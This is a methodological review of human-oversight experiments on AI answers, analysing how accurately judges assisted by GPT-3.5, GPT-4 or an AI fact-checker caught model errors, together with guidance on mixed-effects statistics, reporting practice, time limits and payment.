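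The trial had a 2 × 2 design, which tests two changes at once in all four combinations. About half of the participants, chosen at random, read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers before the conversation. A separately chosen random half learned that they could earn a bonus, but this offer had no significant effect.

After talking to the model, participants' final accuracy was 71%, significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.007). They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong (38%), which is worse than the 50% expected from flipping a coin. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right on about 473 of the other 576 questions (82%), so they got about 103 questions wrong that the model had got right.

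Even the 72 corrections overstate how well people caught errors. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the correct answer this time. In four, people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and in another eight they learned nothing useful, already knew the answer or broke the rules by looking elsewhere. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's mistakes, people found contradictions in what it told them or worked out the answer from several replies.

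The p-value comes from a t-test with one score per person, so it accounts for repeated answers from the same judge but not for differences between questions, each of which came up about four times. If questions of the same kind differed in difficulty with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the p-value would be about 0.04. The finding that people did worse than the model is therefore fairly solid, and the trial provides no evidence that they did better.

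But it shows very little about individual judges. The published test result implies that participants' scores had a standard deviation of about 20 points, which is what chance alone would produce with four questions each. A few participants may have been excellent overseers, but four questions are too few to identify them.

### What the opposing arguments changed

People who read arguments for both answers scored 73%, against 69% for the comparison group. The 95% interval for this 4-point difference runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the arguments could have been useless or quite valuable. If the true benefit were 4 points, a trial of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time.

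In an exploratory analysis, the arguments seemed to help a lot on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong (p < 0.001). The two groups had about 96 people each and gave 72 correct answers in total, so a p-value that small requires a split of roughly 48 to 24. The arguments would then have doubled accuracy on these questions from 25% to 50%, which is still no better than guessing.

The group that read the arguments gave only about 15 more correct answers overall than the group that didn't. If it gave 24 more on the questions the model got wrong, it must have given about nine fewer on the questions the model got right. That loss is small enough to be chance, but it is also what we would expect if the arguments simply made people less willing to follow the model. People who read the arguments did move less towards the model's answer. The average shift would take someone who started at 50% to 74%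 confidence in that answer with the arguments and 83% without them.

A useful aid would make people follow the model less when it is wrong without making them doubt it when it is right. Recchia and colleagues preregistered a test of whether the arguments did this and found no significant effect (p = 0.48). Kenton and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with language models as judges, where open debate helped when the overseen model was wrong and hurt when it was right. The exploratory gain may well be real, but it is weak evidence that the arguments made anyone a better overseer. A new trial could test this properly by registering the comparison in advance and including many more questions that the model gets wrong.

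### Why always agreeing is hard to beat

Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a judge accepts a share h of its correct answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is

0.75h + 0.25c

which is higher than 0.75 only if c is greater than 3(1 − h). The factor of 3 appears because the model gives three correct answers for every wrong one, so a judge has three times as many chances to do harm. The participants in Study 1 rejected about 18% of the correct answers. To break even, they would have had to correct 54% of the wrong ones, and they corrected 38%.

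Judges' initial hunches are also of little use. Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model. If a judge's first answers and the model's answers are wrong independently of each other, the model is right in about 71% of their disagreements. The judge should therefore accept the model's answer unless the conversation reveals fairly strong evidence against it.

Simple deference is therefore hard to beat on accuracy, and it gets harder as the model improves. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the factor of 3 becomes 9. But accuracy counts every mistake equally. If accepting a wrong answer did three times as much damage as rejecting a correct one, the judges in Study 1 would have done better than deference, because they corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than they rejected of the right ones. An organisation that wants oversight mainly to catch rare,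 serious errors should weight the two kinds of mistake by the damage they do before comparing its judges with deference.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues gave people a better chance in Study 2. They hired 106 British freelancers through Upwork, each of whom answered the same 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. In total, they did about 1,700 hours of research.

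A random half also received guidelines, a list of six questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. One task, for example, asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The options differed in one verb. The guidelines suggested looking up both verbs, one of which means to weep and the other to cry out.

The group with guidelines was right 73% of the time (standard deviation 6 points) and the group without them 74% (standard deviation 4). The difference was not significant (p = 0.19), although a secondary mixed-effects analysis of the stated probabilities found a small disadvantage for the guidelines. Neither group did better than always accepting GPT-4's answer.

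This null result is much more informative than the one for the opposing arguments in Study 1. With about 53 people per group, the standard error of the difference is √(6²/53 + 4²/53), or 1.0 point, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to +1. The trial had 90% power to detect a gain of about 8 points, or four more correct answers out of 48, but the interval rules out even a 2-point gain.

The interval applies to other people answering the same 48 questions. If the guidelines' effect had a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, the interval for similar new questions would be about −5 to +2. The 8-point gain would still be well outside it.

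The result doesn't rule out a benefit from better guidelines. Experts reviewed the guidelines for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged 28 of the 72 suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. For Lojban, the figure was only 4 of 18. Recchia and colleagues therefore warn, in the version published in March 2026, that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly."

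Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. That is plausible, because everyone had read GPT-4's argument before searching. But the web may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, and people who had never seen its answer might have made the same mistakes. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by randomly assigning some participants to search before seeing GPT-4's answer.

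### Ten people without any help

Recchia and colleagues also had ten people answer the 48 questions using only web searches. The ten averaged 73%, almost the same as the people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but this alone does not show that the AI was no help.

Ten people are too few to show that. Their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, which gives a standard error of 12/√10 = 3.8 points and, with nine degrees of freedom, an interval of about ±9. The average in the population they represent could be anywhere from 64% to 82%, so GPT-4's answers might have raised accuracy by as much as 10 points or lowered it by as much as 8. The ten were also not part of the randomised comparison, so they may have differed from the others in skill or commitment.

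The group is more useful as evidence of how much judges differ. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main trial (90% and 88%), and two scored lower than nearly all of them (50% and 58%). The other six must have averaged about 74%, with little variation between them. If all ten had been equally skilled, chance would give a standard deviation of about 6 points on 48 questions. The observed standard deviation was 12 points. Subtracting the chance variance leaves a standard deviation of about 10 points for true differences in skill, the figure assumed in the earlier calculations of the design effect.

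This is a problem for small panels, because a panel of five drawn from these ten people could have averaged anywhere from about 66% to 80% depending only on who was on it.

GPT-4's answers seem to have made people's scores much more alike. The standard deviation in the group without guidelines was 4 points, smaller than the 6 points expected from 48 unrelated answers, which suggests that most people were following the same advice. AI help can therefore raise weak judges' scores while holding back strong judges, and the average may barely change. To test this, researchers would have to measure the same people with and without help, because Study 2 doesn't show how the two best unaided researchers would have done after reading GPT-4's answers.

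### Fact-checkers who see only part of the AI's work

Researchers can also set an easier standard by sending people only the cases on which the AI is least reliable. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini's answers. Three trained raters had already judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

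The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted what it found, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used how often the valid runs agreed as its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of all sentences but only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was 62% or lower. Unassisted people did better than the AI on those 280, so always accepting its verdict was a much weaker baseline there than on the full set.

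Jain and colleagues tested what kind of help worked best by dividing Prolific workers into ten groups, each with about 80 active raters. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and the last saw a one-turn debate, which consisted of two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. On average, 72 people per group took part, and each rated about 36 sentences from a set of 611 that included the 280.

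The table gives average accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is reconstructed from the other figures in its row.

| Help shown | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw the reasoning and verdicts followed them too readily, which helped a lot when the AI was right and hurt about as much when it was wrong. People who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. The debate group scored lowest of the ten, at 64.9%, but the interval for its difference from unassisted work runs from about −8 to +3 points. The debate was also twice as long as any other form of help, and nobody had trained the model to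 argue for both verdicts.

### How strong is the evidence for quotations?

Showing search results and quotations was the only form of help that significantly beat working alone (p = 0.023). The gain was 6 points, with an interval from about 0.5 to 12. Jain and colleagues used a mixed-effects model with a random effect for each rater but none for sentences. This matters little here because there were 280 sentences and all ten groups rated the same ones. Even if the benefit varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 20 points, the p-value would rise only to about 0.04.

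The number of comparisons matters more, because nine groups had help and the paper mentions no correction for testing each against the unassisted group. If no form of help had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.023 or lower would be 19%. The real chance is somewhat lower because all nine tests share a baseline. The result is still promising, but it needs to be replicated.

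Jain and colleagues spread participants from an earlier experiment evenly across the ten groups, but they don't say that they divided the pool at random. If they didn't, some of the 6 points could reflect differences between the workers in each group.

The last round of experiments did not confirm the benefit. It included a new unassisted group, whose accuracy on the same 280 sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. The quotations no longer helped (p = 0.65). The full output, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%, significantly below the new baseline (p = 0.004). Without the repeated baseline, the researchers would have wrongly concluded that the full output raised accuracy from 67.3% to 70.0%.

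The paper's highest figure is open to this objection. People decided the 280 doubtful sentences by majority vote, and the AI decided the rest. Overall accuracy was 89.3% when the people were unassisted and 91.3% when they saw quotations. But the unassisted votes came from the first round and the assisted votes from a later one, when many raters had more experience. In the last round, when both conditions were tested at the same stage, accuracy was 90.3% without quotations and 90.5% with them. Most of the 2-point gain therefore probably came from the raters rather than the quotations.

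The evidence for dividing the work between people and the AI is better. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold of 62% because it gave nearly the best result on these sentences, which would tend to overstate the combination's accuracy. But with new ratings in the last round, the combination was again more accurate than the AI alone. People improved accuracy when they handled the cases the AI was unsure about, whereas they did not in the trials by Recchia and colleagues, where they reviewed everything.

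### Who actually took part

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but people can drop out, hand the work to someone else or secretly use an AI. For Study 1, Recchia and colleagues first sought people with no professional experience in medicine or law. So many dropped out before the pilot that the researchers opened the trial to any British Prolific worker with a good approval record. They also replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or failed too many comprehension checks. A speed rule applied after random assignment can make groups unequal. People given two extra arguments to read take longer, so more of the careless readers might have stayed in that group.

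For Study 2, the team chose freelancers who had completed a short version of the task and seemed punctual, committed and cooperative. This was sensible for weeks of work, but the results may not apply to less motivated workers. Three of the first 70 participants dropped out, and the team recruited replacements in the next round. Three dropouts were too few to change the conclusion. Even if all three had been in the group with guidelines and would have scored 90%, that group's average would have risen by only about 1 point.

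At least one person in Study 2 handed the task to someone else, which the rules allowed. If the replacement scored 24 points lower than the original participant would have, the average would fall by less than half a point in a group of 53, but by about 5 points in a panel of five. The replacement also may not have passed the screening, and if the two people split the task, an analysis that treats all 48 answers as one person's work would be wrong.

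Secret use of AI is harder to detect. If people in the unassisted group consult a chatbot, the experiment compares one kind of AI help with another, and the measured benefit of the assistance shrinks. Study 2 banned chatbots and required a screen recording for every question, which makes cheating harder but can't reveal chatbot use on a second device.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026) gives the first estimate of AI use in online research submissions based on direct observation. The researchers matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to 712,930 of their submissions. ChatGPT had helped with 1.0% of the submissions, and the rate had not risen detectably in more than three years.

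At that rate, the problem is negligible. If a chatbot improves someone's accuracy by 20 points, its use in 1% of unassisted sessions raises the baseline by 0.2 points. But earlier estimates for particular tasks are as high as 35%, which would raise the baseline by 7 points, more than the benefit of quotations in the DeepMind study.

The figure for oversight experiments probably lies between these. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use on longer and better-paid tasks, and about half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge, comprehension or reasoning. The histories also covered only ChatGPT, although three quarters of the workers used another AI service at least monthly. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week are presumably more likely than other workers to use it for a study.

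Asking people whether they used AI isn't enough. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% admitted having ever used it on a study. The figure was 14% when workers reported only how many statements on a list were true of them, which hid their answer about AI. But 68% of the workers with matched histories had used AI on a study at least once. If the survey's weekly ChatGPT users did so at the same rate, about 43% of all workers would have used it, three to four times the share who admitted it.

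Bans on AI use have little effect when nobody enforces them. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 cases where a payment decision had been made and the worker had used ChatGPT despite explicit instructions not to. The researchers running those studies paid all 60. About half of the assisted submissions involved multiple-choice answers, ratings or other restricted formats. Most oversight experiments collect verdicts in these formats, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't check.

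Five percent of workers made 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. A randomly chosen panel of five would include at least one of these heavy users about 23% of the time. Even heavy users used ChatGPT for only about 6% of their submissions, so most panels that included one would be unaffected. In an affected panel, a fifth of the judges would have had undeclared help.

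## Choosing and reporting a mixed-effects model

In their Study 2, Recchia and colleagues tested AI-written research guidelines and analyzed the results in two ways. The guidelines had no significant effect when the researchers compared participants' average improvement (p = 0.09), but a significant harmful effect when they fitted a mixed-effects model to the individual judgments (p = 0.010). The estimated effect was almost the same in both analyses, but the mixed-effects model gave a smaller standard error, probably because it was missing a single random slope.

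### The terms of the model

Suppose several judges answer questions with debate and with consultancy, and each answer is right or wrong. A full mixed-effects logistic regression for this experiment is

log-odds of a correct answer = b₀ + b₁x + u₀(judge) + u₁(judge)x + w₀(question) + w₁(question)x

where x is +½ for debate and −½ for consultancy.

Here b₀ is the log-odds that a typical judge answers a typical question correctly, halfway between the two protocols, and b₁ is the average effect of debate. With b₀ = 1.35 and b₁ = 0.6, a typical judge is right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

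Each judge has a random intercept (u₀) for general skill and a random slope (u₁) for the effect of the protocol, as in the model of the 2023 human debates. Here each question also has a random intercept (w₀) and a random slope (w₁). For example, a judge with u₀ = 0.5 and u₁ = −0.6 is better than average but gains nothing from debate, and is right 86% of the time with either protocol. The standard deviation of u₁ corresponds to the judge term in the earlier variance formula. When accuracy is near 80%, a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds is about 8 percentage points.

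The software estimates how widely the judges' and questions' effects spread and how they correlate. That makes eight numbers for this model: two averages, four standard deviations, and two correlations between intercepts and slopes. In the notation of the statistical software R, the whole model is

correct ~ protocol + (1 + protocol | judge) + (1 + protocol | question)

Deleting "+ protocol" from the judge term removes the judges' random slope. The model then assumes that debate helps every judge equally on the log-odds scale.

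### Which slopes a design can estimate

An analyst can estimate a judge's slope only if the judge uses each protocol more than once. Otherwise the analyst can't distinguish a real benefit from a lucky answer. Estimating a question's slope likewise requires more than one answer to it under each protocol, though the answers can come from different judges.

| Design | Example | Slope for judges | Slope for questions |
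|---|---|---|---|
| Judges use both protocols, and questions appear under both | Khan and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Judges use both, but each question appears under only one | Bowman and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Each judge uses one protocol, and questions appear under both | Jain and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Each judge has one session | Carro and colleagues | No | Yes, if subjects appear under both |

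Omitting a random slope that the design can't estimate is only sometimes harmless. If each judge works with only one protocol, the judge's intercept already absorbs any benefit the protocol has for that judge in particular, so the analysis doesn't need a separate slope. The same is true of questions that appear under only one protocol, if the model has a question intercept. But if every judge works with the same protocol, or the questions under one protocol are all easier, no random effect can fix the comparison.

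### Why Study 2 gave two answers

Participants in Study 2 stated a probability for each answer before they saw GPT-4's answer and again after their research. Recchia and colleagues converted the probability given to the correct answer into log-odds, after limiting it to between 1% and 99% to avoid infinite values. They then averaged each person's improvement over the 48 questions.

The average improvement was 1.00 with the guidelines (standard deviation 0.46) and 1.17 without them (standard deviation 0.51). For someone who started at 50%, that is the difference between finishing at 73% and at 76%. With about 53 people per group, the standard error of the difference is

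√(0.46²/53 + 0.51²/53) = 0.094

The difference of −0.17 is therefore about 1.8 standard errors from zero, which agrees with the published p-value of 0.09, allowing for rounding. The 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to +0.02.

The mixed-effects model estimated the difference at −0.16, with a standard error of only 0.060. Its printed equation includes the group, the time (before or after), their interaction, four measures of experience and language, and random intercepts for participants, topics and questions. The term of interest is the interaction, which measures whether one group improved more than the other. But the equation has no random slope to let people in the same group improve by different amounts.

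People did differ in how much they improved. With the 97 participants in the main model, one would expect a standard error of 0.060 if individual average improvements had a standard deviation of about 0.30. The published standard deviations are 0.46 and 0.51. The excess corresponds to true differences between people with a standard deviation of nearly 0.4, which is larger than the 0.29 the model estimated for differences in their general level.

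The first wave of 67 participants shows the same gap. The guidelines group improved by 0.27 less in that wave. Analyzing the participant averages gives a standard error of 0.11 and reproduces the published p-value of 0.018. The mixed-effects model gave a standard error of 0.074 and p < 0.001.

The main model left out nine people who hadn't answered the background questions, but their absence can't explain this. Losing participants should make the standard error larger, and a version with all 106 people and no background questions gave the same pattern of results.

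We can only infer that the model lacked a by-participant slope for time, because a printed equation can omit a term that the analysts fitted. The list of departures from the preregistration doesn't mention a slope either. Recchia and colleagues have released their code and data, which should be enough to check. If the slope is missing, changing (1 | participant) to (1 + time | participant) would add it, and the p-value should move close to 0.09.

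### An easy mistake to make

The statistical literature once gave advice that could lead to this omission. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* that an interaction needs its own random slope only if all its factors vary within the unit, such as a participant. In Study 2, time varies within participants but group doesn't, so an analyst could reasonably conclude that participants need no random slope at all.

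A few months later, Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, called this guideline technically correct but inadequate. The model for Study 2 can't include a by-participant slope for the interaction, because nobody was in both groups. It does need one for time, because the interaction compares the groups' average changes over time. If people change by different amounts, a group's average change depends on who is in it.

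Some other Study 2 results come from the same model. One analysis compares people's probabilities just after reading GPT-4's answer with those after their own research. The guidelines group gained less from the research (−0.21, standard error 0.058, p < 0.001). If that standard error is too small by the same factor, the p-value is about 0.03, so the guidelines may still have made the research less productive. In a further analysis, people with guidelines moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was correct (p = 0.028). That result would no longer be significant if the standard error were 12% larger.

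The equation also has no slopes for questions. This matters most for the overall improvement of 1.17, which has a published standard error of 0.043. If the improvement varied between questions with a standard deviation of 1, the choice of 48 questions alone would contribute a standard error of 1/√48 = 0.14. The improvement would still be many standard errors above zero, but we can learn little from the published standard error about how much people would improve on new questions.

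None of this changes the main conclusion of Study 2. Recchia and colleagues had registered the comparison of participants' averages as the primary analysis and the mixed-effects model as a secondary one.

### Singular fits and failed convergence

Fitting a mixed-effects model means searching for the averages, variances and correlations that best explain the data. If the best value for a variance is zero, or for a correlation is exactly +1 or −1, the software warns of a singular fit. If the search stops without finding the best values, the model has failed to converge. Estimates from a singular fit may still be useful, but those from a model that failed to converge may be wrong.

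A mixed-effects model can estimate a variance as zero even when there is real variation. In Study 2, the fit was singular because the model estimated no variation between the four topics. Questions varied with a standard deviation of 0.85, so the averages of 12 questions per topic would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.25 from chance alone. Even if true differences between topics added variation of the same size, this kind of model would estimate zero topic variance about a third of the time.

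With a small panel of judges, the estimated variation between judges can also be zero when the judges do differ. Suppose five judges each see 20 debates and 20 consultancies, and the true benefit of debate varies between judges with a standard deviation of 8 points. Chance adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 points to each judge's measured benefit. In about 45% of such experiments, the best estimate of the variation between judges would be zero. An analyst who drops the by-judge slope because "judges didn't differ" is relying on an experiment that had little chance of detecting the difference.

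Study 1, the earlier trial with a chatbot, produced both warnings. Recchia and colleagues had planned mixed-effects models with random intercepts for participants and questions, plus terms for topic, bonus offer, numeracy and a reasoning test. Four such models covered seven of their eight hypotheses. The model for the log-odds of the correct answer gave a singular fit, and the model for accuracy failed to converge. The researchers reported no warnings for the two models of how far people moved towards GPT-3.5's answer.

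This isn't surprising with so few answers per person and per question, which leave very little for a random intercept to explain.

Recchia and colleagues responded by reporting a simplified version of every model alongside the planned one. The simplified versions drop the extra predictors and all the random effects, so they treat every answer as independent. The researchers could have made a smaller change by first dropping the two test scores and keeping the random intercepts. They could also have calculated one improvement score per person and compared the groups with a t-test, which cannot fail to converge. Reporting both versions was still much better than showing only the one that worked.

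### Two coefficients that don't fit

The two versions of Study 1's models seem to imply opposite conclusions about whether arguments for both answers helped. The interaction, in log-odds of the correct answer, is +0.17 in the simplified model and −0.17 in the planned model. Neither estimate is significant, but random intercepts shouldn't reverse the sign of an effect in a design this balanced.

Other published figures show which sign is right. People moved towards GPT-3.5's answer by 1.51 when it was correct and by 0.80 when it was wrong. It was correct on three questions out of four, so the average improvement in the log-odds of the correct answer was

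0.75 × 1.51 − 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.93

The group without arguments improved by 1.02. The other group must therefore have improved by about 0.85, and the interaction is −0.17. The plus sign is probably a misprint.

The result for accuracy looks wrong too. The printed effect is −0.12 (p = 0.43), although the people who read the arguments ended up more accurate. That figure fits the difference between the two groups before anyone read an argument, so the table may show the wrong coefficient. The published accuracies imply that the arguments group improved by about 0.3 log-odds more than the other group, with a p-value of roughly 0.15 if all answers are independent.

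That is still not significant, but the corrected figures make the trial's results easier to explain. They suggest that the arguments made people slightly more accurate but less confident in their answers, which fits the worse Brier score of the group that read them.

### How many random effects to include

Barr and colleagues argued that researchers testing a hypothesis should use what they called the maximal model, which includes every random effect the design justifies, as long as it converges. They based this advice partly on simulations in which maximal models performed well. According to *Specifying the Random Effect Structure in Linear Mixed Effect Models*, the simulations covered eight situations that differed in the number of items, whether each item appeared under both treatments, and whether the treatment had any effect.

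Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) replied in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* with simulations showing that a maximal model can lose a significant amount of power. They accepted that a model with only random intercepts can give too many false positives. For typical psychological data, they recommended using a selection criterion to keep only the random effects that the data support, which raised power in their simulations without adding false positives.

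Both sides therefore agree that leaving out an important slope is a mistake. They disagree about what to do when the data can't show whether a slope is important, which is nearly always the case in experiments with few judges.

In the earlier example, five judges each complete 40 sessions. If debate gives every judge the same 20-point benefit, and we ignore differences between questions, a model without a judge slope has 87% power. Adding a judge slope, which is unnecessary here because the benefit does not vary, and using the t distribution with four degrees of freedom reduces power to about 64%. With 20 judges and the same total number of sessions, adding the slope would reduce power only to about 83%.

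Suppose debate has no benefit on average but helps some judges and hurts others, with a standard deviation of 8 points across judges. The model without a slope gives false positives about 9% of the time. If each judge completes 200 sessions instead of 40, the rate rises to 22%.

For a small panel, it is safer to keep the judge slope for the protocol being tested, because the selection criterion will often miss variation between judges when there are only a few of them. Analysts can preserve some power by simplifying other parts of the model, for example by setting the correlation between intercepts and slopes to zero or dropping background variables. If power is still too low, the experiment needs more judges.

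The choice is much easier in Study 2. With about a hundred participants, adding a random slope for time barely reduces power. The variance of people's average improvements was about 2.7 times what the reported model implies, so any sensible selection criterion would have kept the slope. Barr and Matuschek would presumably both have included it.

### Alternatives when there are few judges

Suppose five judges gain 4, 18, 9, −2 and 16 percentage points from debate. The average gain is 9 points, with a standard error of 3.7, and a z-test gives p = 0.015. The table shows the results of methods designed for small samples.

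| Method | Main assumption | Result for the five judges |
|---|---|---|
| t-test on each judge's average gain | Gains follow a roughly normal distribution | p = 0.07 |
| Mixed-effects model with a judge slope and small-sample degrees of freedom | Random effects are normal, and effects add up on the scale used | About the same if sessions are balanced |
| Permutation test that flips the signs of the gains | If debate has no effect on average, gains and losses of the same size are equally likely | p = 0.125 |
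| Bayesian model | The prior describes plausible differences between judges | Depends on the prior |

The t-test is the easiest to check and should usually be the starting point. It gives every judge equal weight, which is sensible when judges complete similar numbers of sessions but wastes data when one has 50 and another has 5. It also ignores variation between questions. Psycholinguists used to deal with this by running one test on participants' averages and another on items' averages, and accepting an effect only if both were significant.

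A mixed-effects model can handle both sources of variation and unequal numbers of sessions. But the usual R packages offer the Satterthwaite and Kenward–Roger corrections only for linear models, and normally report z-tests for logistic ones. Researchers with few judges could fit a linear model to the right-or-wrong answers, which works reasonably well when accuracy is not close to 0% or 100%.

The permutation test doesn't need a normal distribution, but it does assume symmetry, which could also fail. For example, debate might help most judges a little but badly mislead one or two. For a trial like Study 2, analysts can shuffle people between the groups instead of flipping signs. This relies only on random assignment, and with over a hundred participants there are plenty of possible arrangements.

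A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution describing what values were plausible before the experiment. A prior on the variation between judges can keep the estimate of that variation away from zero, which avoids singular fits. But with only five judges, the prior may determine the result. For example, a prior that fixes the standard deviation of the gains at 8 points gives a 95% interval for the average gain of 2 to 16 points, while one that fixes it at 16 points gives an interval of −5 to 23.

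A more realistic prior would allow a range of values, and researchers should show how the answer changes under several of them. Ideally, the range would come from earlier experiments, but oversight papers rarely report how much a protocol's benefit varied between judges.

### What a paper should report

Study 2 is unusually easy to check, because Recchia and colleagues printed their equation and gave standard deviations for participants' average improvements. Without both, nobody could have connected the small standard error to the missing slope. A paper with a mixed-effects model should include at least the following:

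- The full formula, including every random intercept, slope and correlation. "We used a mixed-effects model with random effects for participants" isn't enough, because it could describe either a model with a slope or one without. The paper should also say which protocol is coded as zero and how the software calculated p-values.
- Every coefficient with its standard error, including those of no particular interest. A full table would have made the odd results in Study 1 much easier to spot.
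- The estimated standard deviation of every random effect and of the residual, if there is one, along with any warnings. Where possible, these should come with intervals, since an estimate of zero from five judges is compatible with large differences.
- The number of judges, questions and sessions under each protocol, and how many sessions each judge completed. If the model excludes anyone, as Study 2's main model did, the counts should be those for the model.
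- The rule for simplifying the model if it fails, written before anyone sees the results. One reasonable order is to remove correlations first, then background variables, then question slopes, and to keep the judge slope for the main comparison. Recchia and colleagues registered conditions for falling back to simpler models in Study 2.
- The individual judgments, with a code for each judge and question, the protocol, the date, the stated probability and the correct answer. For studies with human debaters or consultants, the file also needs a code for each of them.

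The file of judgments is the most useful item, because readers who disagree with the published model can use it to fit a different one. It is also easy to share, since the main test in the experiment by Khan and colleagues would fill fewer than a thousand rows. Researchers can replace judges' names with codes, but this may not hide who they are in a panel of five colleagues. The judges should agree to publication before they start.

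## Time limits and payment

A judge may choose the wrong answer because they didn't know enough, ran out of time, or had little reason to keep checking. No regression can separate these causes afterwards, so researchers have to separate them in the design, by choosing how much time judges get and what they are paid for.

### A gap made by the clock

In the story half of the 2022 sandwiching experiment, the timer created the gap between judge and model. Ordinary educated readers can answer QuALITY questions if they have time to read the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes, enough for a sixth to a third of the text. Unaided judges averaged 48.6%, while teams of readers with unlimited time reach about 93.5%. Removing the timer could therefore have added up to 45 points, well over the 28 that the AI assistant added. One fast reader scored 89% alone,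 so the timer created little gap for that person.

If the assistant quotes a sentence to support a claim, a judge who is short of time can check the claim quickly by searching for the sentence and reading the lines around it. A judge who knows no medicine can also find a quoted sentence in a medical paper, but may not be able to tell whether it supports the diagnosis. The gain on QuALITY is therefore good evidence that an assistant saves reading time, but weak evidence about judges who wouldn't know the answer even after reading everything.

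Organisations can also add reading time more easily than knowledge. Three to six people with five minutes each could together read a whole story, but adding more people who know no medicine helps much less with a medical question. A time limit is still a fair model of the problem when an AI system produces more text or code than anyone can read. The useful measure is how many minutes of unaided reading the assistant replaces, and to find it researchers would have to test unaided judges under several time limits.

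The time limit also affects how judges use the help. Conversations about the timed stories averaged 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets, compared with 10.9 turns and 2.0 resets on the untimed exam questions. Judges rarely asked about each answer option in a fresh conversation when they were timed, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether that strategy works on stories.

### Ninety seconds and forty cents

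Before the New York University group ran the human debates, it tried much shorter ones. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) recruited 194 judges on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Each judge had 90 seconds with a story and two possible answers. In some sessions, judges also saw quotations that hired writers had chosen to support each answer. In others, they saw both the quotations and the writers' arguments.

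The researchers used wrong answers that had tempted earlier readers in a hurry, earlier readers with unlimited time, or both groups. They report accuracy separately for each kind of question.

| Readers tempted by the wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hurried and unhurried | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
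| Unhurried only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The quotations added 4 to 10 points and the arguments took away 2 to 5. Anyone comparing the full package with the story alone would have concluded that one-turn debate helped a little.

Low power probably doesn't explain this null result. The released data cover 1,472 questions, and three judges answered each one under each condition. If the main test included all the questions, the standard error for the effect of the arguments is about 1 point, even allowing for the variation between judges and questions assumed in earlier examples. A real benefit of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up.

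Parrish and colleagues worried that the limit made the task artificial. In pilots with 55 judges, they tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference. The small gains from extra time were largest for judges who had only the story, as one would expect if a tight limit inflates the measured benefit of help. But even 120 seconds is at most about an eighth of the time a full reading takes, so judges could only skim the story under all three limits.

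The pay may also explain why more time made so little difference. Judges earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 if they were right. A judge with 65% accuracy averaged $0.41 per question, or $24.60 an hour at one question a minute. At 90 seconds per question, even a judge who was always right would earn only $22 an hour, so using the full time lowered hourly pay as long as more questions were available. The median judge stopped after 54 seconds with quotations alone and 57 with quotations and arguments. The researchers meant the large bonus to discourage guessing, and they mixed in easy questions to catch people who weren't trying, but judges could still earn more per hour by answering quickly.

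### Five minutes and the option to abstain

In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments, since the writers may have needed a chance to answer each other. They hired freelancers through Upwork as judges, kept the best 16 of 32 after a pilot, and gave them five minutes per judgment. They based this limit on how long those 16 had taken in the pilot, so it probably cut few of them off.

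Judges could now abstain, and the researchers changed the bonuses partway through to make abstaining more attractive. The table shows the judgments made after the counter-arguments or, where there were none, at the same stage.

| Bonus scheme | Help besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
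| Original | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Revised | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
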